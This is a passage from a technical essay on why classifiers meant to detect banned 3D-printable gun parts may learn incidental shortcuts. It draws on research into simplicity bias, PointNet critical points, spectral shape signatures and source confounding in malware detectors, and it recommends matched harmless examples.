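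Hermann and colleagues found something similar with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label, and a standard image network relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. They also trained networks to recognise birds against backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match.

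These tests were designed to create a conflict, but Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found one in existing collections of images where texture matters more than outline, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The networks based most of their decisions on a few gradual variations across the picture, such as shading, although the fine detail was more informative. When the researchers filtered out the gradual variations and retrained the networks, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The problem occurred even with the fabric collection, which had 350,000 images. On a standard collection of everyday objects, however, the same filtering raised accuracy by only 0.6%. The harm a shortcut does depends heavily on the subject, and none of these experiments used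 printable parts.

### What a rule costs

More data should eventually help, because a clue that is sometimes wrong leads to more mistakes as the examples accumulate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate when.

They treat learning as a problem of sending a message as briefly as possible. Suppose a developer wants to send a colleague the labels of *N* files that the colleague already has. She can send a rule for working out the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct the rule's mistakes. For a rule *p*, the part of the cost that depends on the choice of rule is

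*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label that she pays for using this rule instead of the best possible predictor. A label to which the rule gives probability *s* costs −log₂ *s* bits, which is the training penalty from earlier in different units. The theory is that a network ends up with the rule that has the lowest total.

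In an invented example, a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and adds 0.05 bits of loss per file. The defining rule, which picks out the working geometry, takes 2,000 bits and adds no loss. For *N* files, the shortcut's total is 200 + 0.05*N* bits, which reaches 2,000 when *N* = 1,800 / 0.05 = 36,000. The shortcut has the smaller total below 36,000 files, and the defining rule does above that.

| Files | Shortcut that loses 0.05 bits per file | Shortcut that never fails | Defining rule |
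|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 9,200 | 660 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 36,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,200 | 200 | 2,000 |

The "never fails" column applies to the chamfer. The chamfer adds no loss per file, so its total stays at 200 bits, and adding more altered copies never displaces it.

Adding one banned design without the chamfer may not be enough to make a classifier learn the defining rule. Suppose 27 of 28 designs have the chamfer, the developer makes equal numbers of copies of each, and half the collection is harmless. A classifier that used only the chamfer would lose about 0.11 bits per file, and the defining rule would do better beyond roughly 16,000 files. But the classifier could also keep the chamfer rule and memorise the one exception, since all the copies of that design look much alike. If memorising a design takes 300 bits, the combined rule takes 500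 and makes no mistakes, so it beats the defining rule at any number of copies. Seven designs without the chamfer would be needed to push the combined total above the defining rule's 2,000 bits. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why a few more independent designs can favour the defining rule when thousands more copies cannot.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training a small network to sort handwritten digits into those below 5 and those 5 or above. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 75% of the images, while the shape always indicated the correct label. A rule that uses only colour has a loss of about 0.81 bits per image, so the theory predicts that the network will rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is larger.

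As predicted, the networks relied on colour when trained on few images and switched to the shape of the digit when trained on more. The switch is sudden in the theory, but it was gradual in these networks because a real network can use a bit of both features for a while. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched with fewer images.

The researchers measured how hard each feature was to learn independently of which feature a network chose, so that the theory would not be circular. For each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature carried any information, and added up the excess penalty until the network had learned it. They used these measurements to predict the training set size at which a network given several features would switch between them. Across all their variations, including the watermark experiment described below, the predicted and observed sizes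 had a correlation of 0.976.

The watermark experiment shows how more data can make a classifier worse. Marty and colleagues changed the labels so that the digit's shape predicted them correctly only 85% of the time. They also divided the images between two imaginary sources, with red meaning a high digit in one and a low digit in the other, so colour was useful only if the source was known. Every image also had a faint watermark in its last column of pixels, taken from a set of 50 patterns for its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, interpret the colour accordingly and get every label right.

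Memorising 100 patterns is hard, and on medium-sized training sets the networks relied mainly on the digit. On large ones they switched to the watermarks. A network that relies on watermarks would score very well on more images from the same two sources but could fail on images from a third. The digit would still work on those images, but the networks favoured it within a limited range of training-set sizes. Colour or memorised examples could take over below that range, and watermarks could take over above it.

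A collection of gun files could easily have the same structure. The files come from particular websites and export programs, and each leaves traces. The working geometry corresponds to the digit. It is an imperfect guide to the labels if they don't always follow function, as with the prop gun among the 2018 pistols, or if a banned part and a harmless one look alike, as with Weinberg's two switches. The traces might separate such files when geometry can't, and a larger collection would make the network more likely to learn them.

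Marty and colleagues tested the theory only on small networks and simple images, because measuring a feature's complexity means training many networks from scratch. The theory also assumes that training finds the simplest rule, but in practice training can end long before it does. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to tell whether a hidden subset of a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) more distinct examples slowed its learning so much that its final accuracy fell. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren lengthened the training in proportion.

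Hermann and colleagues' mathematical analysis also gives less reason than the compression theory to expect more data to help. It covers the whole population of possible examples, so the bias it predicts towards the more available feature doesn't fade as the training set grows. Their experiments on synthetic data used training sets of 3,200 examples, so they don't show what would happen with a much larger set. The results on fabric images suggest that for some subjects the switch comes very late, if at all.

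### When the easiest feature is the right one

Simplicity bias can do harm, but researchers also credit it with much of neural networks' ability to handle new examples, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) briefly reviews this large body of work. A network that favoured complicated rules could fit the training data by memorising it and learn nothing useful.

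Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well the bias suits different tasks. They used a program to search for the activation function that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. For tables of data and for predicting quantities, it found irregular functions that allowed more complex rules and beat ReLU. On four classic image collections, it found almost no improvement, and searches that started from ReLU ended with a slightly smoother version of it. ReLU's preference for simple rules is close to ideal for those images. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so a shortcut that worked on both would have counted as a success.

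A detector is more likely to learn the defining feature if that feature is the easiest to find. For machine-gun conversion devices it may well be, given how well the Columbia lab's signature recognised them by shape alone. A network might learn that shape quickly and then gain little from also learning a chamfer. For a part that looks like ordinary hardware, the network would have to pick out a subtle difference in geometry, and a maker's habit or a trace of an export program might be much easier to find.

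The commenter's word "small" also needs qualifying. Hermann and colleagues found that features covering more of an image were more available, which favours the general outline over a tiny bevel. But networks can also rely on very small features. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks classified images by single telltale pixels, and PointNet, a network that processes shapes as clouds of points, can classify a shape from a small set of "critical" points.

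A developer can also change which feature is easiest to learn, as Teney and colleagues did with dominoes. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph, but the same network used the photograph much more with a specially chosen activation function. To find that function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know about the shortcut and have examples without it. Even with that function, the network went back to relying mostly on the digit after enough training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports more success on the two-class dominoes, where keeping only the top-ranked features produced networks that used the vehicle.

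The choice of network also matters. In Paren's experiments, transformers coped better with unreliable features than multi-layer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, but struggled to learn complex features even with a lot of data. The perceptrons were more easily misled by noise but kept improving on complex features as the data grew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformers were about 35 times larger and had different training settings. Still, it means that a feature's availability depends partly on the network, so a developer can't determine it from the files alone.

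Training on other data first might also help. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned about many kinds of object needs fewer extra bits to describe a complex rule, so it could learn the defining feature from fewer examples. A detector that started from a network trained on millions of ordinary 3D models might therefore learn working geometry more easily. Marty and colleagues didn't test this. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained first on a large photograph collection were still influenced by how available a feature was. Şirin and colleagues found that pretrained models could also rely on smooth variations in texture images, although large models could reduce the problem.

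The most dependable remedy is more varied data. Under the compression theory, a model abandons a shortcut sooner when the shortcut fails more often, and Marty and colleagues point out that drawing examples from more sources is one way to make it fail. For banned designs, that means finding parts by unrelated designers using different software, along with harmless parts that share the banned designs' quirks.

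A trained detector may, but won't necessarily, rely on an incidental feature if that feature appears in nearly all of the banned designs and few of the harmless ones, and if the network can extract it more easily than the geometry that makes the part work. When both conditions hold, the experiments give good reason to expect at least partial reliance, and making more altered copies won't prevent it. The first condition is quite likely to hold for some feature when the banned set is a few dozen designs that borrow from one another. The second depends on the part and the network, so a developer would have to test it.

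## How few points can decide a verdict on a shape

What a detector can mistake for a gun part depends on which properties of a shape affect its score. For PointNet, the point-cloud network in the Columbia benchmark, a theorem shows that a limited set of points on the surface determines the score, so the rest of the object could be quite different without changing it. This looks a lot like premise 2 in mathematical form. But the theorem doesn't show how small the set is in practice, or whether its points lie on an incidental feature.

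### How PointNet scores a shape

In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) place 1,024 points at random on an object's surface, with more points on larger faces. They then shift and scale the points to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

PointNet applies the same small network to each point separately, converting its three coordinates into *K* numbers (1,024 in the standard version). Each number is high for points in some region of space and low elsewhere. PointNet keeps only the highest value of each number across all the points, and a final network computes the verdict from these *K* maxima.

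The maxima don't depend on the order of the points, which is useful because a cloud of points has no natural order. Qi and colleagues compared the alternatives on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of man-made objects in 40 categories. Accuracy was 87.1% with maxima, 83.8% with averaging, and 24.2% with a plain network that received the points as an unsorted list.

Some information is lost before the network calculates anything. PointNet scales every object to the same size, so, like the vibration signature, it would fail to distinguish a conversion device from the oversized desk ornament. (Geometry and the City Lab doesn't say whether its version keeps this step.) Sampling can also lose small details. If a chamfer covers 0.2% of a part's surface, an average of about two points will land on it, and in about 13% of samples none will. A tiny chamfer is therefore an unreliable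 clue, which counts against the commenter's account, but a tiny notch that makes the part work is just as easy to miss. Networks that divide space into a grid have a similar weakness. According to *SliceNets* (2021), a paper on detecting weapons in 3D data, a coarser grid tends to erase thin but distinctive structures such as gun barrels.

### An exact false positive

Suppose *K* is 2 and the sample from a banned part contains four points, a to d. A harmless object shares points a and b but is otherwise different.

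| Point | First number | Second number | Banned part | Harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |
| b | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| c | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| d | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| e | 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| f | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

In the banned part, the highest first number is 3, from point a, and the highest second number is 2, from point b. The final network receives only the pair (3, 2), so c and d have no effect on the verdict. The harmless object has the same maxima, because its other points never exceed 3 on the first number or 2 on the second. The two objects therefore get the same score, and no threshold can block one and allow the other.

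Qi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any *K*. Every shape has a critical set of at most *K* points, formed by taking one point that reaches the maximum for each of the *K* numbers. It also has an "upper-bound shape", which contains every point in space whose numbers are all at or below the shape's maxima. Any cloud that includes the critical set and stays within the upper-bound shape gets the same score as the original shape, because the critical set already produces all the maxima and the other points can't raise them.

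A solid film prop with a real part's outer surface but no working cavity could match the part in this way. The scores will match if none of the maxima come from points inside the real part's cavity and the surface that closes it off in the prop stays within the upper-bound shape. Random sampling would almost never pick the same points from both files, but moving a point slightly changes its numbers only slightly, so the scores would still be close.

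The theorem strictly applies only to the basic network. The full version first aligns the points using two extra networks, which have maxima of their own, so more points can affect the result. Any detector that reduces shapes to a single score must also give some different shapes the same score. PointNet is unusual mainly because a developer can work out which points determined the score.

### Removing the critical points

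When *K* and the number of sampled points are both 1,024, the theorem allows every point to be critical. In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) counted the critical points in the basic network for the ModelNet40 test objects and found an average of 429 per object, or 42% of the cloud.

The researchers then removed the critical set from each object and had PointNet classify the remaining points. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. Qi and colleagues found that dropping half of the points at random lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Dovrat and colleagues conclude that the critical set "is not that critical", because 1,024 maxima contain far more information than a network needs to choose among 40 categories. In the small example, suppose the banned part had a fifth point with the numbers (0, 1.9). Without point b, the second maximum would fall from 2 to 1.9, and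 the verdict would probably stay the same.

They also tried the reverse, keeping only the points that set the most maxima. The table compares the network's accuracy on these points with its accuracy on the same number of points spread evenly over the object.

| Points kept | Most influential points (%) | Evenly spread points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 512 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| 256 | 86.3 | 81.2 |
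| 128 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| 64 | 45.6 | 49.4 |
| 32 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 16.3 |

For these objects, the network's verdict depends on much of the shape rather than a handful of points. Given only the most influential points, the network needed about 250 to come close to its full accuracy. With 64 or fewer, it did better on evenly spread points than on the most influential ones.

In the same paper, the researchers trained a separate network to choose eight points from each object. A PointNet trained on only those points reached 83.6%, against 61.6% with eight evenly spread points. But the choosing network first processed the whole object, so its choice of points could itself carry information about the category. Although eight points can convey the category, this result doesn't show that an ordinary PointNet relies on so few.

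The results of the removal experiment may not carry over to gun parts, for several reasons. Removing individual points doesn't remove a feature. If 20 sampled points lie on a chamfer and five of them are critical, the other 15 remain after the removal and may produce nearly the same maxima. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reliance on a few points, but weaker evidence against reliance on one small area. A detector also has only two categories to separate, so it may need much less information than a network with 40. Average accuracy can also hide weak spots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, found that adding or removing a few deliberately chosen points could often change PointNet's verdict.

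### Small clues that matter

A small deciding set isn't evidence of a shortcut, because the theorem holds for every basic PointNet, whatever it has learned. Even a network that recognised working geometry perfectly would have critical points, and they would lie on that geometry.

The heights of a few cuts along a door key's edge determine which lock it opens, and the shape of the handle doesn't matter. A detector for copies of one particular key would do well to rely on those cuts and ignore everything else. But an incidental feature can be large, such as a decorative shell that covers most of a part. To test premise 2, a developer needs to know where the deciding points are and whether the part would still work without the feature they belong to.

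Qi and colleagues plotted critical points for everyday objects and found that they roughly traced each object's skeleton. If the same is true of gun parts, PointNet relies more on general layout than on small details such as a bevel. This fits the evidence that networks often rely more on features that cover more of the input. But general layout can also be incidental. If every banned file in a collection shows a long, thin part and every harmless one shows something compact, the detector could separate them by length alone, and it might then block a curtain rod bracket.

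### Pictures of the object

The other network in the benchmark works from pictures of the model. Qi and colleagues report that an earlier network of this kind, using 80 views, averaged 90.1% accuracy across the ModelNet40 categories, compared with 86.2% for PointNet. They attribute the gap to fine details that images capture but point clouds lose. Finer detail could help a detector recognise a functional notch, but it also makes a chamfer or a maker's habitual surface pattern easier to learn.

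Pictures of the outside of a shape can't show an enclosed cavity, so a hollow working part and a solid replica may look the same from every angle. But PointNet can sample the inside walls, because they are part of the mesh.

The best-known case of a network misclassifying a harmless printed object as a gun is a toy turtle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used a standard photograph classifier and chose "rifle" at random as the wrong answer to aim for. They adjusted the colours on the turtle's surface over many simulated views until the classifier gave that answer, allowing for changes in lighting, camera noise and printing errors. Then they printed the turtle in full colour and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and only two as a turtle.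 It labelled an ordinary print of the same turtle correctly every time. The classifier also labelled a baseball, made in the same way, as an espresso in 59 photographs.

The experiment shows that an image network can report a rifle where nothing is shaped like one, since the turtle's shape never changed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the work as perhaps the first to wrap such a pattern around a complex 3D object. Ordinary STL files contain no colours, however, and the method wouldn't affect a detector that renders every model in the same plain grey. The later work by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the printing case because it changes the points themselves. Both groups designed their examples deliberately, with full access to the network, so neither result indicates how often an ordinary toy would set off a false alarm.

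Ordinary mistakes are more likely to come from resemblance. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) tests image networks on printed objects, some of which have similar shapes or are mirror images of each other. The researchers picked the 20 pairs that their own network represented most alike, involving 18 objects. On these objects, the network they had tuned for the task was right 63.4% of the time, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, 49.4%. Every network did worse on them than on the full test set. The selection makes the test deliberately hard, but a detector would face similar pairs whenever a gun part resembles common hardware.

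### Hearing the shape of a part

The benchmark's geometric signature isn't a trained classifier, so it can't learn a shortcut in the sense of premise 2. It can still treat different objects as a match, for reasons mathematicians have studied for decades.

To find the frequencies at which a surface would vibrate, a program solves the equation

Δφ = λφ

Here φ describes a pattern of vibration across the surface, and Δ, the Laplace–Beltrami operator, measures how much the pattern at each point differs from its surroundings. The equation has solutions only for certain values of λ, and higher values correspond to higher frequencies. The complete list of these values is the surface's spectrum. *WESD* (2012) explains that Shape-DNA, a widely used signature, consists of the first *N* values.

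For a sphere of radius 1, the list begins 0, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. For a sphere of radius 5, every value is 25 times smaller, so the list begins 0, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.24. If a program divides each list by its first non-zero value, both begin 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, and size no longer affects the comparison. *Computing Shape DNA using the closest point method* (2018) includes this division in its definition of the signature. A developer who wanted to distinguish a conversion device from an oversized ornament could leave out the division or check the object's dimensions separately.

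In 1966, the mathematician Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum, or whether its spectrum of frequencies determines its shape. Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert showed in 1992 that it doesn't, by constructing two flat drums with different outlines and identical spectra. Such pairs seem to be rare. According to *Spectral descriptors for deformable shapes* (2011), mathematicians generally believe that most surfaces with the same spectrum also have the same distances between points, measured along the surface. Martin Reuter and colleagues relied on that belief when they proposed Shape-DNA. *Surface Eigenvalues with Lattice-Based Approximation In comparison with analytical solution* (2022) notes that one use they had in mind was copyright protection, which, like detecting banned designs, requires software to recognise copies of known designs.

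*Instant recovery of shape from spectrum via latent space connections* (2020) also gives practical support to the belief that very different shapes rarely share a spectrum. Its method reconstructs shapes from their spectra, which would be impossible if such matches were common. An exact match between a conversion device and an unrelated coat hook is therefore unlikely.

The more serious problem is that different objects can have the same distances along their surfaces. A mirror image has the same spectrum as the original, so a left-handed part matches a right-handed one. The same happens with a thick plate that has a round peg on one face and another plate that has a round hole of the same width and depth in the same place. The peg's wall and flat end have the same dimensions as the hole's wall and floor, so every distance along the surface is the same and the spectra are identical. A part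 with a peg where it needs a hole won't fit, but the signature can't distinguish the two plates. *Riemannian Geometry and Molecular Surfaces I* (2022) points out that shapes with the same spectrum must still share coarse properties such as volume, which for a surface means its area. The two plates have the same surface area, although they contain different amounts of plastic.

Near matches will be more common than exact ones. *Local Shape Spectrum Analysis for 3D Facial Expression Recognition* (2017) notes that a small change to a surface produces a small change in its Laplace–Beltrami operator. Fine details mostly affect the higher frequencies, which a signature with only the first *N* values leaves out. This makes the signature less sensitive to an incidental feature like the chamfer, but it could also hide a small detail that makes a part work. Because the Columbia detector checks each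 connected piece separately, one piece that resembles a banned design could cause it to block a large, harmless assembly.

These detectors make partly different mistakes, so a developer could block a file only when two of them flag it. PointNet would probably give the plate with a peg and the plate with a hole different scores, because the points lie in different places. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms of this kind, but it would also miss any device that either one missed. Nor would it help with Weinberg's two switches if their points, pictures and frequencies were all similar.

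## What the harmless examples contribute

Training a classifier on the same banned examples but different harmless ones can change its verdict on a file. Whether an incidental feature can become a shortcut therefore depends as much on the harmless examples as on the banned designs.

The training penalty explains why. Suppose a classifier looks at only one feature. For files that have the feature, the score *s* with the lowest penalty satisfies

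*s* / (1 − *s*) = (*B* × *b*) / (*H* × *h*)

where *B* and *H* are the numbers of banned and harmless files, and *b* and *h* are the shares of each that have the feature. Suppose the two groups are the same size and every banned file has the feature. If 1% of the harmless files have it too, the right-hand side is 100 and the score is 0.99. If half of them have it, the right-hand side is 2 and the score falls to 0.67, although the banned files are the same. If they all have it, the score is 0.5 and the feature is useless as a clue.

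A classifier therefore learns how two particular collections differ, which may have little to do with why one of them is banned.

### Hobbyists' files and household scans

Suppose a developer gets her banned designs from a forum where hobbyists draw parts in CAD (computer-aided design) programs. For harmless examples, she downloads a research collection of scanned household objects such as mugs and shoes. A scanner measures many points on a surface, so even a flat side becomes thousands of tiny triangles, while a CAD program can describe a flat rectangular side with just two. The household objects are also larger than most of the hobbyists' parts.

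In this invented collection, every banned file has fewer than 50 triangles per square centimetre and describes a part under 6 cm long. Every scan has more than 200 triangles per square centimetre and describes an object over 8 cm long. Rules based on mesh density, length and working geometry would each sort the training files perfectly and do equally well on held-out files from the same two sources, but they disagree on files from elsewhere.

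| New file | Triangles per cm² | Length | Density rule | Length rule | Working-geometry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's shelf bracket | 15 | 4 cm | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Police scan of a seized gun part | 800 | 4 cm | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Scan of a thimble | 800 | 2 cm | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

The bracket matters most because 3D printer owners print many small parts drawn in CAD programs. A detector that had learned the density rule could block much of this ordinary work even after scoring perfectly in testing.

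This problem is called source confounding. The label is correlated with the source of the files, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source. Rebuilding every mesh to the same density would make the density rule useless, but scans also tend to have slightly bumpy surfaces and rounded edges, which would remain. Length is harder to deal with, because a conversion device's size is part of what defines it.

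### The harmless files in the two gun collections

The Columbia benchmark's harmless shapes include scans of everyday objects, which could create the problem just described, and mechanical parts, which help to prevent it. The mechanical parts come from CAD programs and have sharp edges and flat faces like the conversion devices. Geometry and the City Lab doesn't say how many of each the benchmark contains.

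Sharp edges alone are unlikely to explain the published scores unless the test set contained almost no CAD parts. If every device had sharp edges and a network used nothing else, its AUC would be 1 − *h*/2, where *h* is the share of harmless test shapes with sharp edges. At most about 12 of the 1,000 harmless shapes could then have sharp edges for the point-cloud network to reach its AUC of 0.9938, and at most two for the image network to reach 0.9989. A combination of clues, such as sharp edges on a small number of simple faces, could separate the groups much better, and the results don't rule out that the networks used one.

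Source confounding is less of a concern for the 2018 gun images, because Li and colleagues took all their models from one website. The toy guns and gun-like objects among their harmless classes also force a network to learn more than the rough outline of a pistol. Cups and horses add little, since almost any feature of a gun distinguishes it from them. But if the 30 models were spread evenly over the ten classes, only about 18 were harmless, and a set that small could easily differ from the guns in some accidental way. The researchers don't report how many of the network's errors were toys classified as guns, which would be the most useful figure for judging what it had learned.

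Neither project shows that its networks relied on such a feature. Researchers in malware detection have varied the harmless examples on purpose, so their work helps show how much the choice can matter.

### Packed programs

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program so that it unpacks itself when run. Malware writers use it to hide their code from scanners, and legitimate companies use it to make downloads smaller or to protect their code from copying. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, a 2018 paper, warned that a classifier could easily learn that "packing = malicious", since most of the packed programs in its training data were malware.

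Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They mainly used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it features that can be read from a file without running it. They trained it on 3,956 packed malicious programs and 3,956 unpacked harmless ones. On new programs of the same two kinds, it wrongly flagged 2.64% of the harmless ones and missed 3.82% of the malicious ones. On 12,647 packed harmless programs, it wrongly flagged 23.4%.

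The researchers then packed the programs themselves, using nine widely available packers. In one experiment, they used four of the packers on the harmless training programs and the other five on the malicious ones, then swapped the packers for the test. Across every possible division of the nine packers, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, whereas guessing would have given 50%. It had learned to recognise the packers instead of what the programs did. The packers were easy to recognise, since a separate classifier trained to name them did so almost perfectly.

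Changing the harmless half of the training set greatly reduced false positives. A classifier trained with only unpacked harmless programs flagged 99.76% of the harmless test programs that the researchers had packed. When all the harmless training programs were packed instead, it flagged 16.03%, which is still high. The training set was the same size each time and its malicious half was always packed, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of harmless examples.

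The 99.76% is much higher than the 23.4% in the first experiment, probably because the harmless test programs in the later experiment had gone through the same nine packers as the training malware. The first experiment used programs that other people had packed, and the harmless and malicious ones often came from different packers. A shortcut causes the most false positives when harmless files carry exactly the same trace as the banned ones.

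Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed programs to six engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The makers of all six said their engines used machine learning on features read without running the program. For each packer, the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless ones, depending on the engine and the packer.

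In these results, the engines flagged malicious programs at almost the same rate as harmless ones. One engine flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones. For every engine and packer, the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, so a verdict on these files was practically useless for determining whether a program was malicious. The researchers' own classifiers could often distinguish packed malware from packed harmless programs, so the engines did even worse than those experiments would suggest.

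Such verdicts can also introduce errors into later training sets. Many researchers use VirusTotal to label their examples, so a packed harmless program that the engines flag may enter a new collection as malware. The wrong label then strengthens the shortcut that a correct one would have weakened.

### App stores and buffer sizes

Packing could be a special case, because it is designed to hide what a program does. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for similar problems more widely, in 30 papers from leading security conferences. They found sampling bias, meaning data that doesn't represent the real problem well, at least partly present in 90% of the papers. They found spurious correlations, their term for shortcuts in the data, in 20%. The 20% figure may be an underestimate, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a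 classifier uses a shortcut if its developers never tried to explain its decisions.

An experiment with Android apps directly tests source confounding. In a large public collection of apps, about 80% come from Google Play, but among apps that at least ten antivirus products flag, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps without accounting for their source will therefore get two groups from largely different stores.

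Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other, then trained and tested two kinds of detector on each.

| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN: accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN: share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
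| OPSEQS: accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS: share of malware caught | 88.3% | 73.4% |

When all the apps came from one store, both detectors missed far more malware, but their accuracy hardly changed because ten in eleven apps were harmless. Where the apps came from probably explains some of the difference, because the address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app. It might not explain all of it, since malware on Google Play has already passed Google's checks and may be harder to detect.

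Shortcuts can also arise within a single collection. Arp and colleagues examined code samples used to train software to detect a common security flaw, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Blocks of 32 characters appeared 116 times, 115 of them in safe code. In a recording of network traffic, ordinary activity seemed to stop just as an attack began. A rule that only counted data packets caught 99.6% of the attack traffic while flagging 0.1% of the ordinary traffic. An elaborate system of neural networks caught 88.2% at the same false-positive rate. The recording contained no busy but harmless period, so testing on it could not reveal whether the rule would mistake one for an attack.

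### Do newer detectors still do this?

The warning is now well known. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 guide, recommends reading Arp and colleagues' list of pitfalls before designing an experiment. But recent work suggests that correcting one imbalance may just make a classifier rely on another.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on six mixtures of programs. Half of each mixture was packed malware and half was harmless programs. The packed share of the harmless half varied from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. To see what the network had learned, they fitted a simple decision tree to imitate its classifications, noted which features the tree relied on most, and examined the corresponding bytes by hand.

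When none of the harmless programs were packed, the top feature was usually a short byte sequence that a common compiler produces. It appeared in 69% of the harmless programs and about 8% of the malware, where packing had mostly hidden it. Once the researchers added packed harmless programs, the top feature was usually a fragment of a code-signing certificate, which identifies the company that published a program. When 40% of the harmless programs were packed, one such fragment appeared in 67% of the packed harmless programs, 61% of the unpacked ones and 4% of the malware. Certificates remained the main clue even when every program was packed. Another type of classifier showed much the same pattern.

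A certificate is some evidence that a program is harmless, because legitimate companies sign their software more often than criminals do. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, so developers should decide in advance what they want a system to learn. A detector that relies on certificates will be more likely to flag harmless programs by amateurs who don't sign their work. It may also miss malware that carries a valid signature, as Stuxnet did.

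*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) examined two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and divided each network's score among the bytes that influenced it. For harmless programs, 26% of the influence in one network and 41% in the other came from empty padding, which compilers leave between sections of a program. For malware, the figures were 9% and 11%. The program's code accounted for about half of the influence in every case, so the networks didn't rely on padding alone. But all 210 harmless test programs came from one Windows 11 folder, so the high padding figures might reflect how Microsoft builds its software.

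These studies show that familiar training methods still produce shortcuts, but neither tested a commercial product. Mohammed and Zhang reused programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had gathered in 2017. A decision tree can also only approximate how a neural network reaches its decisions. Perasso and colleagues tested network designs from 2018 and 2019. The results are better evidence about the training data than about the best antivirus software in 2026.

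Other research suggests that packing itself is less of an obstacle. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification*, a 2023 paper, explains that common packers leave parts of a program untouched, so a classifier can often still identify it. Aghakhani and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify most packed programs. When they trained and tested it on programs from a single packer, it flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of the harmless ones and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of the malware. Because the harmless and malicious programs shared a packer, the classifier had to tell them apart by other features, though these often had little to do with the programs' behaviour.

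### Matched negatives

The single-packer experiment partly applies the usual remedy, which is to use matched negatives. These are harmless examples that resemble the banned ones in everything except the defining feature. In the formula at the start of this section, matching makes *h* equal to *b* for each incidental feature, so only the defining feature, which no harmless file has, helps to separate the groups.

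*Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, a 2025 paper, applies the idea to a detector for packing, where packing is the defining feature and malice is incidental. Its packed examples come from both harmless and malicious programs, so the network can't simply treat malware as packed.

For a gun-part detector, the developer would collect harmless parts by the same designers, from the same websites and in the same file formats, and alter them in the same ways as the banned designs. She could also edit a copy of each banned design to remove its working geometry and label it "harmless". Edited copies have a great advantage over the methods in earlier sections because they keep the designer's other quirks, including ones that nobody has noticed. The chamfer from the invented collection would appear in both the banned and the harmless examples, even if the developer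 never noticed it.

Editing a banned design to make it harmless can leave a trace, such as an unusually smooth patch where the working geometry used to be. A classifier might learn that files with the patch are harmless and block similar harmless parts that lack it. To prevent this, the developer would have to make comparable edits to the banned copies in places that don't affect how the part works.

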